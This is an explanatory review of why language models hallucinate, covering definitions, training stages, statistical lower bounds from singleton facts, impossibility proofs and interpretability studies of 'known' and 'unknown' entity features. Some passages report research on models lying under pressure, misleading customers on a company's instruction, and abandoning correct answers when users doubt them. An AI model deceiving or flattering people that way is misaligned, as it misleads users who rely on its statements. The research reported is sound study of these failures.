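# Why language models hallucinate, and how their error rates have changed since 2023

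## What counts as a hallucination, and how is a language model trained?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. When a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper written mostly at the AI company OpenAI. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the initials, and added that the fund trades on the New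 York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in film and television production, or the PanGenome Graph Builder, genetics software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues presented in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). Someone who had heard of neither could have answered "I don't know", and someone who had heard of both might have asked which field the question came from, but the chatbots did not respond in either way.

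### Nonsense, lies and fiction

The definition excludes many other errors, including gibberish and spelling mistakes. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, and Kalai and colleagues put them in a separate mathematical category from both valid text and plausible errors. A misspelled sentence such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?" gives the reader no false belief about the world, whereas a hallucination causes trouble because it looks like a correct answer.

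Lying is harder to separate out, because it means stating something that contradicts what one believes, and people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) work around this by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. For example, they prompt the model about the 2020 US poverty rate once in a way that gives it a reason to misstate the figure, and three times neutrally. If the neutral answers agree and the pressured answer differs from them, the model has lied. If the neutral answers are false and the pressured answer matches them, the model is mistaken but honest.

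The neutral answers may also disagree with each other entirely, in which case Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief on the matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Some researchers call such answers confabulations, a narrower term than hallucinations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term where a model answers without the knowledge to support an answer, so that repeated attempts are arbitrary or incompatible. The PGGB answers were probably confabulations too, but one reply from each chatbot is not enough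 to confirm this.

When a user asks for a short story about a bank that never existed, the false sentences in the story are clearly not hallucinations. They are performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes these from sincere assertions.

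*Can LLMs Lie? (2025)*, by contrast, counts a falsehood as a lie even when the model was instructed to tell it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a company instructs a chatbot to sell a product by any means and the chatbot misleads a customer, the assertion is not performative to the customer, who doesn't know about the instruction.

### False compared with what?

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it described output disconnected from the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover ordinary factual mistakes.

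This history leaves two kinds of hallucination, and Liu and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, but the model's summary states that the company beat expectations. The summary contradicts the text the user supplied, so anyone can find the error by reading the article. In the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. The user supplied no text that the answer could contradict, so it has to be checked against outside facts. The model also correctly described the themes of Murakami's novels, but under Liu and colleagues' definition one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination.

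Many papers call these kinds "intrinsic" (contradicting the supplied text) and "extrinsic" (everything else), but the meaning of "extrinsic" in particular varies between papers. In the older usage, it covered statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for statements that are inconsistent with the model's training data, and distinguishes these from factual errors in general. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If the model answers Tokyo instead of Paris, *HalluLens* would classify this as a factual failure and not a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training data.

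Bang and colleagues have reasons for comparing a model's answers with its training data instead of the world. The truth about the world can be disputed, while the training data are fixed. Invention and lack of knowledge also need different remedies, since a model that declines to answer avoids inventing things but knows no more than before. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues had to work around this by assuming that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia and by asking about things that do not exist. The person who asked about the Olympics also still has a wrong answer, stated as fact. For questions about the world, comparing answers with the world seems more useful, and by that standard Tokyo is a hallucination.

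The text supplied to a model sometimes conflicts with the facts. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this as a hallucination, and one who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues would require every test to state what counts as the truth, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs? (2026)* points out that the choice of definition shapes what a test measures, which matters when comparing error rates.

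### Right, wrong or no answer

When a factual question has one right answer, a model can be correct, be wrong, or abstain by declining to answer or responding with "I don't know". For PGGB, "Production Guild of Great Britain" would have been correct and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" was wrong. Kalai and colleagues also count a request for more context as an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, uses the same three categories and ranks errors as worse than abstentions.

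Keeping three categories matters because a model can reduce its wrong answers in two quite different ways, by knowing more or by answering less. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, and nobody would use it. (Published "hallucination rates" also divide the wrong answers by different totals, which is one reason they disagree.)

Real answers do not always fit the scheme used by Kalai and colleagues, which they acknowledge is deliberately simple. For example, "I would guess it's the Production Guild" falls between an answer and an abstention, and a long reply may contain twenty claims of which two are false.

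When a model should abstain depends partly on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Similarly, if a language model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Its confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its words or from a figure it states when asked.

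Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer. Calibration does make a model's stated confidence usable, but someone still has to decide how low that confidence may go before the model should abstain, and the right cut-off is presumably different for a pub quiz and a drug dose.

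### The stages of training

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns text into a probability for each possible next token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the numbers, and each stage of training uses a different signal to determine which way to adjust them.

**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model works through a very large body of text, predicting the next word at each point. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty.

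OpenAI notes that the training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets the same credit for predicting a false sentence as for a true one. The model still learns a great deal because much of what people write is accurate. But it also learns the text's errors and outdated claims, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns biologists, and its knowledge stops at the date when the text does.

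A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers. *How AI Actually Works*, a teaching guide from Binghamton University, describes these examples as a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. This training adjusts the model to reproduce the example answers word by word, so it promotes accuracy only to the extent that those answers are correct.

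**Preference training** starts with people comparing two or more answers to the same request and marking the one they prefer. Having a person judge every answer produced in training would be far too slow, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were once the only reliable source of such judgements, and that much cheaper machine-generated data later became a workable alternative. With either source, the score measures predicted approval, so it penalises a falsehood only if the judges tend to notice falsehoods and mark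 them down.

The last stage is **reinforcement learning with a correctness reward**. Developers give the model problems with known answers, such as mathematics exercises, and a program rewards it only if its final answer matches the known one. Developers rely heavily on this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reward is the only training signal that checks truth directly, but it checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number through faulty working is still rewarded. The method also cannot be used on problems without known answers.

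Developers do not always follow this order strictly. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude on machine-written documents that looked more like pretraining text than like example answers, and then did more reinforcement learning.

Two other tools are used after training, while the model is answering. Retrieval fetches relevant passages from a chosen collection of documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. Web search lets the model query a search engine and read the results before it replies. Both supply knowledge the model may lack, but the model can contradict the text it is given. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. Retrieval returns a page explaining that Freedonia is an invented country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no capital, but the model still answers "Freedstadt".

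## Why does learning from true text still produce false statements?

Models pick up some falsehoods from the text they train on, but they would still produce false statements if all of that text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for certain kinds of fact, a well-calibrated pretrained model will state falsehoods at a predictable minimum rate even when trained on entirely true text. Kalai and colleagues later generalised the result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

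Predicting text well and writing true text are different goals. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, and so is one that suggests "salad". But if a model uses the same probabilities to write sentences about people's lunches, nearly all of them will be false, because each person could have eaten many different lunches and ate only one.

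### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Judging is easier, so a model that is bad at judging some kind of statement must also be bad at writing valid statements of that kind.

In the judging task, all the plausible statements on some subject are divided into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A coin toss determines whether the judge sees a statement drawn from a body of entirely true text or an error picked at random from *E*. The judge has to decide whether the statement is valid, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it gets wrong.

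A language model can serve as the judge without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model writes a false statement. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the true text that those statements make up.

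Suppose, for example, that a body of true text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people and mentions each person equally often. Pairing each person with each of 365 dates gives 365,000 plausible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It has no information about the other 200 people, so for each of them it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates.

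Each birthday the model has learned gets a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge accepts it. Each possible date for each remaining person gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects all of these statements, including 200 true ones. Those 200 account for a fifth of the true text, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling that gives 20%, subtracting |*V*|/|*E*| lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points, and δ is zero, so the model must write false statements at least 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its random dates is right.

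The factor of two comes from how the judge can go wrong. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the test presents it with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|). Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to the judge's error rate. If the judge instead rejects true statements that make up 20% of the text, a model with δ = 0 must put 20% of its probability on statements the judge rejects. Very little of that can go to true statements, because there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

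### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The model in the example could have avoided every error by writing "I don't know" about the 200 people. This is consistent with the bound because it raises δ. The model would put all of its probability on statements the judge accepts, which make up only 80% of the true text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero.

Pretraining penalizes this solution. The penalty is −log *p*, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a sentence that appears in the text. A smaller shift, from an 80/20 split between people the model has learned about and people it hasn't to a 90/10 split, would raise the average penalty by about 0.04.

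Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. At *s* = 1, the average penalty changes with *s* at a rate of δ, up to sign. If δ is not zero, a small change to *s* in one direction would lower the penalty, so training has not finished. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, which seems a safe assumption for large models.

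The direct evidence is more limited. OpenAI's 2025 preprint cites GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But calibration over four options is a different quantity from δ, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their version of calibration takes too much computation to measure for many models.

The bound in the proof applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether it produces one word at a time or whole documents at once. Writing one word at a time, which people often blame for hallucinations, may also contribute, because a model that has started a sentence with "Adam Kalai's birthday is" has to finish it somehow. The OpenAI preprint notes that people also speak one word at a time.

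### Facts that appear only once

The example assumed that 200 birthdays were missing. Nobody has this number for a real model, but it can be estimated with an old method.

If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. This is because a sighting picked at random from the 100 and moved to the end of her list would be of a new species only if that species appeared nowhere else on the list, which is true of 20 of the 100. Statisticians call the chance of seeing something new the missing mass. Alan Turing devised this estimate of it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

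For a language model, the equivalent of the 20 sightings is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala call such facts "monofacts". If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, then roughly 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same sources will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

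To derive an error rate, Kalai and colleagues assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each question has one right answer drawn at random from a list of possible answers, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but sums don't, because a model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to numbers it has never seen together.

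The proof uses a neat trick, which Kalai and colleagues set out in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Training cannot depend on the birthdays of people who never appear in the training data, so one may as well imagine drawing those birthdays after training has finished. Whatever the judge has already decided about the 365 dates for such a person, its expected misclassification rate is then one half, no better than tossing a coin. The bound doubles that, so the whole of the missing mass counts towards the error rate. With a probability of at least 99%:

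error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. The numerator above it is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for chance variation in which examples end up in the training data.

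Suppose a calibrated model (δ = 0) has trained on 100 million examples with a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90% and the bound falls below zero, so it rules out no error rate.

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate |
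|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The singleton rate is 20% throughout the table. In practice, a larger collection of text might repeat more of its facts, but Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody writes down anywhere else. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which presumably turns some repeated facts into singletons.

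The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On new questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, this simple model's error rate is at most 20.1%, which is close to the minimum the theorem requires.

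Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary is a little loose, even apart from the correction terms. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people, and the theorem assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Einstein's birthday therefore counts many times. If obscure people make up a larger share of users' questions than of mentions in the text, the error rate should be higher than the theorem predicts.

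Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text lowers the error rate only to the extent that those examples replace answers, and the theorem already allows for them. The problem remains because obituary writers know the date of birth, and a model that imitates obituaries learns to state a date with the same assurance, whether or not it has come across the right one.

### Errors about facts that are not rare

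Country capitals appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound sets no meaningful minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But rarity can't explain the mistakes they make about other things that are neither rare nor arbitrary.

Counting letters is one example. According to the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with some answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1. These models struggle because they receive text as tokens, not letters, and "DEEPSEEK" is split into something like D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, gets the count right by first spelling the word out letter by letter. The two DeepSeek models probably had similar training data, so the difference seems to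 lie in how well each can represent the problem.

The "Is it valid?" bound also covers this case. If no model of a certain type can be used to tell valid statements from errors, then every model of that type will produce some errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, older models that predict each word from the two words before it. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so it must get at least half of them wrong, no matter how much text it was trained on.

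Invented references are harder to explain. Academics publicize their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's website, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason that pretrained models must invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention a case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for filing fictitious court decisions.

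In an example from the OpenAI preprint, three chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007, though he completed it in 2001.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation also causes these errors. A model has to fit a very large number of facts into a fixed set of parameters, and it stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, because poor representation is hard to establish except by observing the errors, whereas the singleton rate can be measured in advance. The explanation does fit with one remedy, which is to let the model look references up. A database built from the training data should help if the model has stored the references badly, but not if they were missing from that data.

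The preprint also lists causes unrelated to rare facts. Models make mistakes on questions that resemble common ones but differ in some crucial way, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Other questions, such as what an encrypted message says, would take an impractical amount of computation to answer.

### Experiments with small models

If the theory is right, raising the singleton rate should raise the hallucination rate, and making a model less calibrated in the right way should lower it. Miao and Kearns tested both predictions in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data.

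The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models wrote rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the slope one would expect from the singleton rate alone, but miscalibration also increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

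Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. To deliberately disturb the calibration, they repeated a small part of the training data many times, which makes a model more likely to produce the repeated facts and less likely to produce ones it has barely learned. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy was no lower than just before the repetition began, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

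In the GPT-2 models, repetition reduced hallucinations only when it came at the start of training, and only by 8–10%. At the end of training, it made them more common. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so 8–10% is probably a better guide than the 40% figure. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they do not belong.

The experiments support the direction of both predictions more strongly than the exact formula. Miao and Kearns chose not to test the inequality strictly because the size of each effect varied considerably between models. The models were very small by current standards and learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a replication by someone further removed from the theory would be useful.

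Kalai and Vempala assume that facts are arbitrary, so they treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, pointing out that it leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything. In science, some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. For example, a chemist who knows many stable compounds can make an educated guess at a new one.

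Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each of these statements has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will average one discovery per hallucination. If the chance is 10%, it will average nine hallucinations per discovery. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted how many proposals exactly matched results that appeared after the training data ended. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more matches. So a developer who repeats facts to reduce hallucinations may also reduce correct guesses, at least in fields where plausible guesses are sometimes right.

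### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", although their paper's title sounds like a claim that every language model must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do make that claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Their argument relies on the theory of computation, not on rare facts or calibration.

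"Hallucination is Inevitable" considers a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by some function *f* that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*. The proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. It numbers all the models in a given class, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then defines *f* so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which means that every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

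A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to each question must now differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. Model 3, for example, is wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues start with the models and then construct a truth that contradicts them. This shows that no model can match every possible *f*, but not that a model must be wrong about birthdays or any other subject people ask about. The proof also doesn't establish how often errors occur, even though it shows there are infinitely many. A calculator that failed only on exact powers of ten would fail infinitely many times, but its errors would be rare.

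Xu and colleagues do offer some more concrete cases. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes 2^*n* entries, which is over a billion for *n* = 30, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs, and it follows that any model which always answers yes or no will be wrong for infinitely many of them. (They also restate the result about infinitely many errors, but their printed proof relies on the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*, so it shows only one error per model. The proof by Xu and colleagues does not have this flaw.)

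These arguments all depend on the model giving an answer. The halting result applies only to models that must output yes or no, so it would not apply to a model that could reply "I can't tell". Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, any output other than *f*'s is a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". But in discussing practical implications, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their main theorem does not cover models that can consult a database or other outside source.

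The OpenAI preprint disputes the claim that hallucination is unavoidable by describing a system that never hallucinates. The system combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be much use as a chatbot, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. On this view, the statistical bound applies only to pretrained models that have remained calibrated, and later training can break the calibration.

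In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some errors are inevitable but deny that this explains the errors people see in practice. That seems right, because the limits of computation don't explain why a model invents a court case.

Giving up calibration, however, is not enough to prevent hallucination. Working with Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model with a positive innovation rate, meaning that it sometimes produces statements that were not in its training data, will with high probability hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. If true and false statements look alike when the model has seen neither, and false ones are far more numerous, then almost any new statement it makes will be false. More training data would not help a model that kept innovating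 at the same rate. The result depends on the assumption that unseen truths look like unseen falsehoods, which holds for birthdays but not for arithmetic.

To avoid false statements about arbitrary facts, then, a model has to stop guessing at what it has not learned. This makes it less calibrated in the sense of δ, because its output no longer resembles the training text. It can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, where confidence matches accuracy. The model that learned 800 birthdays could state them with full confidence and abstain on the other 200, and every answer it gave would be correct. To do so, it would need a way to tell which birthdays it has learned.

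## Can a model tell when it does not know, and does fine-tuning teach it to answer anyway?

Language models carry some information about which facts they have learned. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also got encouraging results on open questions by having a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true.

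They also trained each model to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it knew one. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint, as it should. On new kinds of task, the predictions were somewhat useful but poorly calibrated.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar signal in models trained on synthetic biographies. When tested on people missing from the training data, the models predicted wrong details with too much confidence, but with less confidence than they had in details they had learned. So a model can be overconfident and still have a usable signal of when it does not know. Researchers have looked inside models to find out whether a chatbot's answers depend on that signal.

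### Familiar names and unfamiliar ones

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once.

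One feature was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine". Another, the unknown-name feature, was active on a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

To see whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer some of them without intervention. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could activate the feature's direction, it declined far less often.

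Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly, although it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. All the effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with a tool trained on the pretrained model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model, which Google had fine-tuned on examples of declining to answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

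In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model and used it to form hypotheses about which features activate or suppress others. They then tested these hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

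One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. If the text is not laid out as a conversation, Claude completes the sentence, in one case with "pickleball". In a conversation, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The tracing suggests that the conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Claude declines by default. The unfamiliar name activates them further.

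When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made Claude answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

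This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, with no features suppressed, when asked for a paper by their less famous colleague Josh Batson.

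The Karpathy case suggests how a model can invent references even though references are not rare in its training data. Recognising an author's name is enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then has to produce a plausible title. The wrong titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have the same cause, but nobody has traced how the models produced them.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The interventions are good evidence that such a mechanism exists in one model, but they don't show what share of that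 model's hallucinations the mechanism explains.

### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, the basic computing units of a model, whose activity distinguishes false answers from true ones. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the activity of as few neurons as possible.

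In six open models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough for a classifier to judge whether an answer was hallucinated. With Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier was right about 82.7% of trivia answers, compared with 68.4% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 96.7% and 69.6%. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about things that do not exist.

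Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as cats having feathers), give up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe, and that guessing is one form of it.

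The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the pretrained versions of the models, and in most of the models, fine-tuning changed these neurons less than it changed others. This suggests that the tendency to answer anyway exists before fine-tuning.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. They could again detect hallucinations from a handful of neurons, but switching those neurons off had only a small effect. It lowered one model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Their scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so these figures don't show whether the model made up fewer answers.

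In that model, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. The classifier could probably have chosen quite different neurons and done about as well. The selected neurons look more like indicators of a signal spread across the model than a switch for hallucination. Gao and colleagues also found that turning them up or down was not enough to control hallucinations.

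### Imitating answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that supervised fine-tuning can teach models to make things up. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts, and said fine-tuning mostly teaches the model what to do with those facts.

Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to state information it has. Another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If the film did not appear in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a title without having that information, even though the example answer is correct.

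More careful fact-checking would not solve this, because the people who write the examples rarely know which facts the model has learned. The problem also arises when another model writes the examples. Schulman predicted that a small model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts that the small model has not.

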